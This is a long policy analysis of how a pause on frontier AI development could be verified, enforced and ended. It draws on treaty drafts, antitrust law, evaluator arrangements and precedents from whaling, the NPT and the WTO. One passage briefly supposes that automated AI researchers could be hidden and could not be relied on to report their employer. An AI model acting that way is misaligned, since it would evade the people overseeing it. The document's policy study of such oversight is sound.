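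Chips that people already own are the hardest to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public information, so governments with spies and tax records could do better. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

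Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. This is because large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment, while small ones look like ordinary buildings. A government might also try to hide chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal them, which nobody had seriously investigated before.

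| What the parties want to know | How inspectors can find out | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| How many new AI chips there are | Count them at the factories | Thieves take chips in transit |
| What a declared data centre is doing | Visits, cameras, meters, reruns of declared work | The operator refuses access to protect its secrets |
| Whether a secret data centre exists | Satellites, electricity and sales records, informants | The site uses less than about 10 megawatts |
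| Whether anyone is doing forbidden research | Interviews, code reviews, informants | The work needs only a few people and chips |

### The draft treaty of November 2025

The most detailed plan for using these methods comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would last until superintelligence could be built safely, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states.

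The treaty would limit training by the number of calculations it takes.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit on training compute is one-tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. People could keep using existing models and developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

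Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two standard servers, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary companies. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using electricity data, compulsory reports, informants and surprise inspections. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, the parties would try to replace some in-person inspection with monitoring devices built into the chips.

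A rough calculation shows why the cap is so low. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, which is 40 per cent of its top speed. A cluster of *N* chips therefore needs *C* / (*N* × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds to complete a training run of *C* calculations.

| Size of hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years |
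| 100 H100s | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days |

A secret data centre just small enough to avoid detection by satellite could pass the forbidden level in three days, while a cluster at the legal limit would take five years. Inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and spies to find clusters between these two sizes, which differ 600-fold. Someone could also try to link many small legal clusters over the internet, which is one reason the treaty would restrict research that makes cheating easier.

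The limits also become less protective as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving every eight months. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ calculations four years from now would perform as well as a run 64 times as large today. The treaty would therefore also forbid research that advances frontier AI. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list, and any unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had broken the research ban.

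A state that openly builds superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure, then economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, the other parties could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work, which presumably includes sabotage or force. Such threats might work against a small country, but they are much less convincing against the United States or China, whose cooperation the treaty requires. If either withdrew, the other's main response would be to resume development too. A similar threat did not keep the Soviet Union from ending the nuclear test moratorium in 1961.

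Scher and colleagues think that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will is missing. They also argue that two countries are not enough. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

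### Watching people as well as chips

Research is much easier to hide than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

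Two things help the inspectors. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips. And the people able to advance frontier AI probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher lists 28 ways to check what they and their machines are doing. Some of the most practical are:

- full-time auditors at the leading companies, like the resident inspectors that US regulators have kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978
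- AI tools that scan a company's code and report only suspected violations, so that its other secrets stay private
- statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions that no forbidden research is under way
- private interviews with researchers
- rewards, legal protection and even asylum for whistleblowers and their families

The US Securities and Exchange Commission shows how rewards for whistleblowers can work. It pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. California's 2025 frontier AI law already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but doesn't offer them a share of any fine.

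Whistleblowers may still come forward very late. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 but secretly ran a germ weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A secret AI project in a closed country could be far smaller, with fewer people who might expose it.

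A right to inspect can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, and the other state cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one. A government that makes such a demand accuses another in public and may be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. An AI agreement could avoid this by choosing some sites at random, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

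Scher guesses that making the research a crime would reduce the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls this speculative. Automated researchers add to the uncertainty. A developer can copy them easily and hide them more easily than a human team, and inspectors can't count on them to report their employer. But privacy and employment laws are less of an obstacle to monitoring them closely than to monitoring people.

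Several imperfect methods can add up to a strong deterrent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence), and the rest monitor chips. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a cheater, the chance that at least one would succeed is

> 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88 per cent

In the earlier example, this would deter a party that stood to gain 400 by cheating unseen, but not one that stood to gain 1,000. Against a secret cluster with undeclared chips, only the three layers that rely on people may work, which lowers the figure to 66 per cent. The layers may also fail together. For example, a government that can frighten its scientists into silence weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

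### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside experts can work inside an AI company without a treaty. These *embedded evaluators* work on the company's premises, with access to its systems and staff, but remain independent of it. After Amodei promised in September 2026 to give evaluators such access, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also called for embedding outside organisations.

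These public statements were short, and an evaluator's value depends on the details of the arrangement. On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on what the arrangement should include. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five requirements.

| Condition | What it requires | What could go wrong without it |
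|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership by the company, no other major business with it, and no pay that depends on the findings | The evaluator softens its report to keep a customer |
| Several viewpoints | More than one organisation, with freedom to publish disagreements | A single group's blind spot goes unnoticed |
| Transparency | Public findings, direct access to the board, and only limited, temporary redactions | The company keeps bad news private |
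| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against lawsuits and loss of funding | Evaluators avoid subjects that anger the company |
| Access | The same systems, data and offices as highly privileged employees, and private talks with staff | The company chooses what evaluators see |

METR's 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic met some but not all of these conditions. METR published its findings, for example, but its team had only six days at OpenAI, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The forum would allow redactions to protect trade secrets, customers, privacy or public safety, but only for a limited time. Any new contract between a company and an evaluator is therefore worth checking for the length of access, the rules on redaction and the company's right to end the arrangement.

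Even giving an evaluator full access would not guarantee that a pause holds. The forum wants evaluators to assess risks and company practices, but rivals in a pause need to know whether the company has really stopped. An agreement could require the evaluators to send the other parties a short weekly certificate that no forbidden training had taken place. If the certificate did not arrive, the others could demand an inspection within days. The certificates would reveal very little about the company's technology, and the company could not end the evaluators' access without alerting its rivals.

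Embedding evaluators also gives spies more people with privileged access to bribe or impersonate. The evaluators might also grow friendly with the staff they work beside, as inspectors in other industries have done. The agreement could limit both risks by rotating individual evaluators and having them work on the company's own secured machines.

### When a pause between competitors is illegal

The antitrust risk to American companies depends on how a court classifies their pause. Courts normally condemn outright an agreement to limit output, but they judge most other agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

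Felstead compares several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing. The legal risk grows as the promise becomes firmer.

| Arrangement | How well it would hold | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company decides on its own whether to pause | Badly | Low | There is no agreement between competitors |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Better | Moderate | One company's failed test still keeps another's product off the market |
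| The companies promise each other to pause, with inspections and penalties | Well, if inspectors can detect cheating | High | The contract itself is evidence of an agreement to limit output |
| Congress orders all of them to pause | Well, if regulators enforce it | Very low | The companies are obeying a law |

Safety might not be a good defense even under the rule of reason, because that test is about competition. The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from engineers in 1978. Felstead thinks a court could be more sympathetic to AI companies, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never dealt with the companies. But the companies would have to risk years of lawsuits to find out. A friendly administration could not fully protect them, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too.

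The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have opened a public inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several submissions ask for protection for AI safety work. The guidance could describe which kinds of pause the agencies would judge by the rule of reason. This would reassure companies but would not bind the courts.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers another possibility. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But Congress wrote the law mainly to increase production, and a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to stop.

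A statute requiring every frontier developer to pause would be cleaner, and it could give inspectors a right of entry and set fines for violations. Competitors can lobby for such a law together, because antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to government. But Felstead considers a statute the least likely remedy in the near term, and it would not bind developers abroad. He also warns against a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, which could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

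On September 3, 2026, five state legislators who sponsored frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues write that the companies should negotiate the framework together and let third parties verify it. They argue that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act, but they also want state, federal and international measures.

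The statement sets no threshold, length or penalty, so the companies would have to negotiate all three. It also calls for a joint agreement and outside verification, both of which Felstead thinks would increase the legal danger. The legislators may be able to reduce that danger. Under a doctrine from 1943, federal antitrust law generally does not apply to private companies that carry out a clear state policy under active state supervision, so a state could try to authorise and supervise a pacing framework. It is uncertain whether courts would accept one state's supervision of an industry that sells everywhere.

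Even a voluntary promise can have some legal force. The FTC has acted against companies that broke public promises about privacy, on the ground that they had deceived consumers, and investors can sue over misleading statements. But these laws punish only deception, so a company that openly announced a change of policy before restarting would probably be safe.

### Threats and rewards for China

American law cannot make Chinese developers stop. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

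The supply of advanced chips and chipmaking machines is the most obvious thing to restrict. If a pacing deal is worth 50 to China and continuing without one is worth 60, China will refuse. But if the United States can credibly threaten restrictions that would reduce the value of refusing by 20, to 40, China does better by signing. The table shows how this can change.

| Situation | Value to China of signing | Value to China of refusing | China's better choice |
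|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 50 | 60 | Refuse |
| Restrictions only if China refuses | 50 | 40 | Sign |
| Restrictions whether or not China signs | 30 | 40 | Refuse |
| Restrictions only if China refuses, but they cost it just 8 | 50 | 52 | Refuse |
| No threat, but better terms | 65 | 60 | Sign |

So the promise to lift restrictions matters as much as the threat to impose them. The United States may find it hard to make that promise believable, because it has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 for reasons unrelated to any pause. Chinese negotiators may expect those limits to continue whatever they sign. The threat also weakens as China learns to make better chips itself. And China can respond with its own restrictions, as it did in 2025 when it limited exports of the rare earth metals that American manufacturers need.

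Better terms, like threats, can give a country a reason to keep to a pause. A shared ceiling that let China catch up would address the complaint that a pause would leave it permanently in second place. The United States could also offer chips as a reward, but more chips would make cheating easier. It would be safest to release them gradually as China complied, and to put them in data centres that inspectors from both countries could enter. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting other countries with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

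### Researchers who promise to stop work

Researchers, like governments and companies, can commit themselves in advance. They could promise to stop work on more capable models if a stated threshold was crossed and enough of their colleagues made the same promise. A trusted outsider would keep the names secret until, say, 40 per cent of a company's research staff had signed. Nobody would have to risk their career alone, and managers would know that they could lose the people they needed if they crossed the threshold.

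OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how powerful such a threat can be. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. He was back within five days. But Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, and they wanted their company to carry on. Researchers who refused to build stronger models would give up pay and shares, perhaps with no other employer ready to hire them.

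A pledge also fails if other people can do the work. In the mid-1980s thousands of scientists and engineers at American universities promised to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program. Government laboratories and defense contractors continued the research without them. AI companies may soon be able to replace reluctant researchers with AI systems, so a pledge would probably be most effective if it began before research was largely automated.

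The pledge should define the threshold and the work that stops, and allow safety research to continue. It could also name a panel to decide when the threshold has been reached, since employees deciding for themselves would face the same pressure to find reasons for continuing that Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic. If employees at only one company signed, the pledge might give a competitor the lead. It would be better to count signatures at every leading company and have the pledge take effect at all of them on the same day.

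### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump told federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella had called for embedded evaluators earlier that month.

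Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that each company should establish:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from breaking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
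3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls too
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though its text suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, the vice president also praised cooperation with AI companies as an alternative to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

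Five days later Trump announced a task force to work with the companies. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Since the FTC enforces antitrust law, its chairman's involvement may make companies less nervous about discussing safety together, but it gives them no formal protection.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on several, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

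| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hired an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, if possible |

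These dates make it easier to notice when a company does nothing. But the commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty, though it risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

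The accord does not commit companies to a pause, because no auditor's finding obliges them to stop, but it could help support such a commitment later. Auditors who already know a company's systems could confirm a pause much sooner than newcomers, and the regular meetings could produce shared definitions of dangerous abilities. To turn the accord into a pause agreement, the parties would have to add a common threshold, a duty to stop when a model reaches it, and a right for auditors to alert the government and the other companies, since auditors report to the company's own board under the accord.

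It also covers only American companies. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement set a shared limit without inspections or penalties, and both governments could accept it because neither wanted to give AI that control anyway. A joint pause, by contrast, would require both to give up something they want. Joint guardrails for frontier AI would need at least an agreed list of dangerous abilities, a channel for reporting incidents and a way for each side to check the other's large data centres. The two governments' AI dialogue could work on the list and the reporting channel before either side was ready to admit inspectors.

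### What exists and what does not

The next table shows how far each device had got by early December 2026.

| Device | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite searches for large data centres | Existing | Miss sites below about 10 megawatts |
| Legal protection for AI whistleblowers | Existing in California | Offers no reward and doesn't reach secret projects abroad |
| White House accord | Existing, but voluntary | No duty to pause and no penalties |
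| Outside auditors under the accord | Being tried, with hiring due by December 31 | No date for finishing the work |
| Embedded evaluators | Being tried | Companies can limit access and redact findings |
| US–Chinese talks on AI | Being tried | Neither side has to admit inspectors |
| International tracking and inspection of AI chips | Only proposed | Existing chips without a known owner |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Only proposed | No convincing penalty for the United States or China |
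| Pacing framework negotiated by the companies | Only proposed | May breach antitrust law |
| Federal law requiring a pause at a threshold | Only proposed | Doesn't bind foreign developers |
| Throttling China's supplies to win a pacing deal | Only proposed, though chip export limits exist | China may doubt that the limits would end |
| Conditional pledges by researchers to stop work | Only proposed here, though scientists have used similar pledges before | Companies may replace the researchers |

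## Ending the pause without freezing the status quo

If inspections and penalties make a pause hold, the parties may have trouble ending it. Under the Waiting Agreement, for example, the ban on space claims would last forever if the conference never met.

### How a temporary hold becomes permanent

During a halt on training, the leading company keeps selling the best model on the market, and no newcomer can build a better one. After two years, it has earned more revenue and its customers have designed their software around its product, so the company may come to like a pause it opposed at first.

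Other people also adapt to the pause. Auditors earn fees from inspections, and workers keep jobs that better AI would have taken. These groups know what they would lose if the pause ended, but many of the people who would gain, such as patients who need a drug nobody has discovered, don't know they are losing anything because of the pause.

The body that runs the pause employs inspectors and lawyers whose jobs depend on it. They can favour prolonging it in perfectly good faith. Politicians would blame them for an accident after an early restart, but not for a medicine that arrived late. (A custodian of escrowed models has influence to lose as well.)

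Finally, a few parties may be able to prevent the pause from ending. If lifting it requires every party's consent, a single government can refuse, or demand an unrelated concession before agreeing.

A pause with an end date can also fail in the opposite way and lapse because the parties can't agree on how to extend it. Governments have experienced both problems.

### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body through which governments regulate whaling, voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero starting with the 1985/86 season. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes cast, or 24 of 32, and passed 25 to 7, with five abstentions.

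Many supporters of the commercial whaling moratorium described it as temporary. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) collects their statements. The United States asked for a ten-year moratorium in 1974, and British delegates said in 1981 that they wanted "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Morishita worked for a Japanese government institute and favours whaling, but these quotations come from the International Whaling Commission's records.

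The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* sets catch limits at zero for the first season "and thereafter". By 1990 at the latest, the Commission had to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and "consider" other limits. Whatever this review found, the ban would continue unless three-quarters of the members voted to change it.

By 1994 the Commission had accepted a cautious scientific method for calculating safe catches. But its *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) notes that members still had to complete a wider management scheme before anyone could use the method, and they never completed it. The reasons for the ban had also changed. Some governments now opposed whaling on principle, so no estimate of whale numbers could have changed their minds. Also in 1994, members created a sanctuary in the Southern Ocean where they prohibited commercial whaling regardless of whale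 numbers.

In 2010 the chair and vice-chair of the International Whaling Commission proposed a ten-year compromise. Members would accept some whaling under the Commission's control, and the whaling countries would catch substantially fewer whales. Morishita blames the plan's failure on the moratorium's symbolic importance, arguing that opponents rejected the deal because it seemed to lift the ban, even though it would have saved whales.

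At the 2018 meeting, members reaffirmed the moratorium by 40 votes to 27, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Changing the catch limits required 51 of those 67 votes, so the whaling side was 24 short of ending the ban, and its opponents were 11 short of making it explicitly permanent. Japan proposed letting a simple majority change the limits, and lost. It then announced that it would leave, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) complained that the Commission had never properly considered changing the moratorium, as it was supposed to do by 1990.

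The ban on commercial whaling still stands. In October 2026, supporters of whaling proposed a resolution as a step toward resuming it, but a delegate withdrew the resolution on the last day of the meeting, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

The lasting pause was arguably the right result. In the Commission's 2018 Florianópolis Declaration, members credited it with helping some populations recover. The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026) puts the number of humpbacks now migrating to Antarctica at about 50,000. But humpbacks had legal protection from the 1960s, so the moratorium can't explain all of their recovery. A better argument is that earlier limits had failed partly because whalers cheated, and inspectors can check a total ban more easily than a quota. Soviet fleets secretly killed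 roughly 180,000 more whales than they reported.

The drawback was that dissenting countries stopped taking part. The Commission's treaty record shows that the whaling moratorium doesn't bind Norway or Russia, because both kept their formal objections to it. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and has since hunted whales commercially in its own waters, though it stopped whaling in the Antarctic.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

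The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five kept theirs but promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and many expected this inequality to be temporary.

The negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty postponed deciding how long it should last. After 25 years, a majority of the parties would choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. Neither choice would end it immediately, and the text doesn't cover what would happen if no majority formed. Thomas Graham, the top lawyer at the US arms control agency, argued in a law journal before the deadline that the treaty would continue in that case. If he was right, a deadlock would suit the nuclear powers.

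By the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference, 111 states had sponsored a proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely. Fourteen others, including Indonesia and Malaysia, supported an alternative that Malaysia described as a rolling series of 25-year periods. In the conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia objected that an indefinite extension would give the nuclear powers a "carte blanche". Rolling periods could also have lasted forever, but they would have given the other states a regular legal occasion to hold the nuclear powers to their promise.

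The parties could not agree on how to vote, so the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, asked delegates to agree only that a majority for indefinite extension existed. The Acronym Institute calls this an "ingenious device". The delegates adopted the decision without a vote. Malaysia's delegate replied that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have gone differently.

In return, states without nuclear weapons got a package that included stronger reviews every five years, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, according to *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020). A Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability".

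The NPT became permanent, but accountability has been weak. In 1996 negotiators finished a treaty banning nuclear tests, as the package required, but it has never entered into force. They have not agreed to ban the production of material for bombs. In May 2026 a review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row, this time mainly because of a dispute over Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Once the extension was permanent, the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the NPT expire.

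Yet it may well have been right to make the ban on new nuclear powers permanent. Graham notes that in 1968 American officials foresaw a world with as many as 28 nuclear powers, and today there are nine. Governments that expected the treaty to expire might have started preparing weapons programmes. The same argument doesn't justify permanent privileges for the five recognised nuclear states. The drafters of an AI agreement could make a dangerous activity hard to legalise while setting an expiry date for any special rights of the leading states.

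### The WTO's ban on digital duties

In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software, and set up a work programme to study electronic commerce. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) traces what happened next.

The promise cost governments little revenue at first, because companies sold few products that way. Members renewed it at most of their ministerial conferences, roughly every two years. It lapsed after the conferences of 1999 and 2003, which failed for other reasons, and members later restored it. As digital trade grew, several developing countries began to worry about losing customs revenue and the freedom to set their own policies. Members never agreed on whether "electronic transmissions" included the value of a film or only the data that carried it.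 Governments could also trade their consent to renewal for concessions on other issues.

In 2022 members added an expiry date for the first time. In 2024 they agreed that the promise would end at the next conference or on March 31, 2026, whichever came first.

That conference met in Cameroon in March 2026. The United States wanted an extension of nearly five years, while Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two. The US trade representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) reports that 164 members had agreed to the longer extension. The WTO decides such matters by consensus, so the ban expired although both sides wanted to extend it. The conference chair said "we ran out of time", according to Bloomberg's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026).

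Türkiye dropped its objection in May. But the WTO's General Council met in October without reviving the ban, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Smaller groups have made their own commitments. An agreement among 67 members includes a lasting ban on digital duties between them, and a similar promise by 23 members took effect on May 8. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as the official keeper of the 67-member agreement.

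The lapse has probably done little harm so far, because duties on downloads are hard to collect. It also gives developing countries back a choice they had kept postponing. An accidental end to a pause on dangerous AI could be much worse, because developers would be ready to restart the same day.

| Hold | If members cannot agree | Votes needed to change that | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling | The ban continues | Three-quarters of votes cast | In force after 40 years |
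| NPT | Unclear from the text | A majority of all parties | Permanent since 1995 |
| Digital duties, from 2022 | The ban expires | All members | Expired in March 2026 |

### Choosing the default rule

Suppose five parties have paused AI training and must now decide whether to lift the pause. Each favours lifting it with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. If lifting the pause takes all five, the chance that they lift it is

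> 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent

So the pause would probably continue even though each party is likely to want it to end. If four votes are enough, the chance rises to

> 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 74 per cent

Suppose instead that the pause expires unless all five vote to extend it. The probability that they all do is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent, so the pause almost always ends.

That may be welcome if the parties have finished their safety work, but the rule also has to work if they haven't. In the next table, each party has an 80 per cent chance of favouring an end to the pause if the work is finished, and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't.

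| Rule | Chance the pause ends if the work is finished | Chance it ends if the work is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting needs all five | 33 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| Lifting needs four | 74 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| A simple majority decides | 94 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Extension needs four | 99.3 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Extension needs all five | 99.97 per cent | 67 per cent |

The last rule, which resembles the WTO's, would end a pause before it had served its purpose two times out of three, and the first would just as often prolong a pause that had already served its purpose.

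The best voting rule depends on how much worse it is to end the pause too early than to continue it too long. If the work is as likely to be finished as not, requiring four votes to lift the pause is better than a simple majority when ending too early is more than 4 times as bad. Requiring all five is better than requiring four only when it is more than 64 times as bad. Someone who fears extinction may think it is that much worse, but if all five votes are required, the parties should expect the pause to continue after it has served its purpose.

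Real parties don't vote independently, and some have a fixed interest in the result. If one of the five always opposes lifting the pause, a unanimity rule makes ending it impossible. If four votes are enough, the other four must all agree, and the chance of that is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. Unanimity is even harder to reach in large groups. If each of the WTO's 166 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all would accept it is only 19 per cent.

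One compromise is to let the pause expire by default but make each extension harder to get than the last. The first could need three of the five votes, the second four and the third all five. If the work is unfinished, as defined in the table, the chances of getting these extensions are 94, 74 and 33 per cent. The parties could easily extend the pause once, but they would need broad agreement to keep it going for decades.

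### Choosing an exit condition

A vote on ending the pause is easier to defend if the parties have already agreed on the condition for ending it. They can end it on a set date, when AI meets a safety standard, or when scientists and the public accept that it should end.

| Exit condition | Who judges | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nobody needs to | The date arrives before the research is finished |
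| Safety standard | An independent technical panel | AI passes the tests but is unsafe, or no AI could ever pass |
| Scientific consensus | Scientists, once somebody decides who counts as one | A small group holds out, or people with a stake in the answer choose the scientists |
| Public support | Voters, legislatures or pollsters | The result depends on the question, or some of the people affected have no say |

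A fixed date is the hardest to dispute, but research may not keep to a timetable.

PauseAI wants development to resume when people can build "provably safe" AI. It proposes a clear condition partly to address a worry, which it attributes to Bostrom, that fear could make all AI development taboo and permanently deprive people of its benefits. But its standard might also block those benefits permanently. Mathematicians can prove that a program meets a precise specification, but nobody has written one that captures everything people mean by safe AI. A limit on the estimated risk, with an agreed method for estimating it, would be more achievable, though less reassuring.

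Under the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025, which more than 71,000 people have signed, the prohibition would end only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition covers concerns a safety test would miss, since people might reasonably reject a perfectly controllable superintelligence that left them without work or political power.

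The statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether either condition has been met. According to the Center for AI Safety, policy analyst Dean Ball objected that it lacked details on how to carry out a moratorium, and blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus can motivate people to work them out. Alexander's defence works for an open letter, but a treaty would need those details.

Public support is especially hard to define. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that, in the polling behind the statement, 64 per cent of Americans agreed with it and 5 per cent supported the status quo. But according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent thought that people should never develop superhuman AI. If those people never changed their minds, a requirement of 75 per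 cent support could never be met, while one of 60 per cent could. The drafters' choice of threshold could therefore make the prohibition permanent. They would also have to decide which countries' publics to count, and how to measure opinion where people can't safely disagree with the government.

Neither AI companies nor the staff who run the pause should judge whether the conditions are met, since both have a stake in the answer. A workable arrangement might combine the conditions. Before the pause, the parties would choose a panel to report on safety by a fixed date. National legislatures would then vote on the report, and the default rule would apply if the legislatures didn't agree.

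### Does pacing protect whoever is ahead?

Critics of the 2026 proposals suspect that the leading companies want rules that will keep them ahead. When Amodei called for compulsory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that more regulation would probably strengthen Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

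David Sacks made a similar charge in September. Berkowitz reports that he wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic didn't slow down voluntarily, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". *Regulatory capture* means an industry shapes the rules to protect itself instead of the public. Both companies have since held back a model or delayed training, which partly answers Sacks, but they chose the terms themselves and the delays were short.

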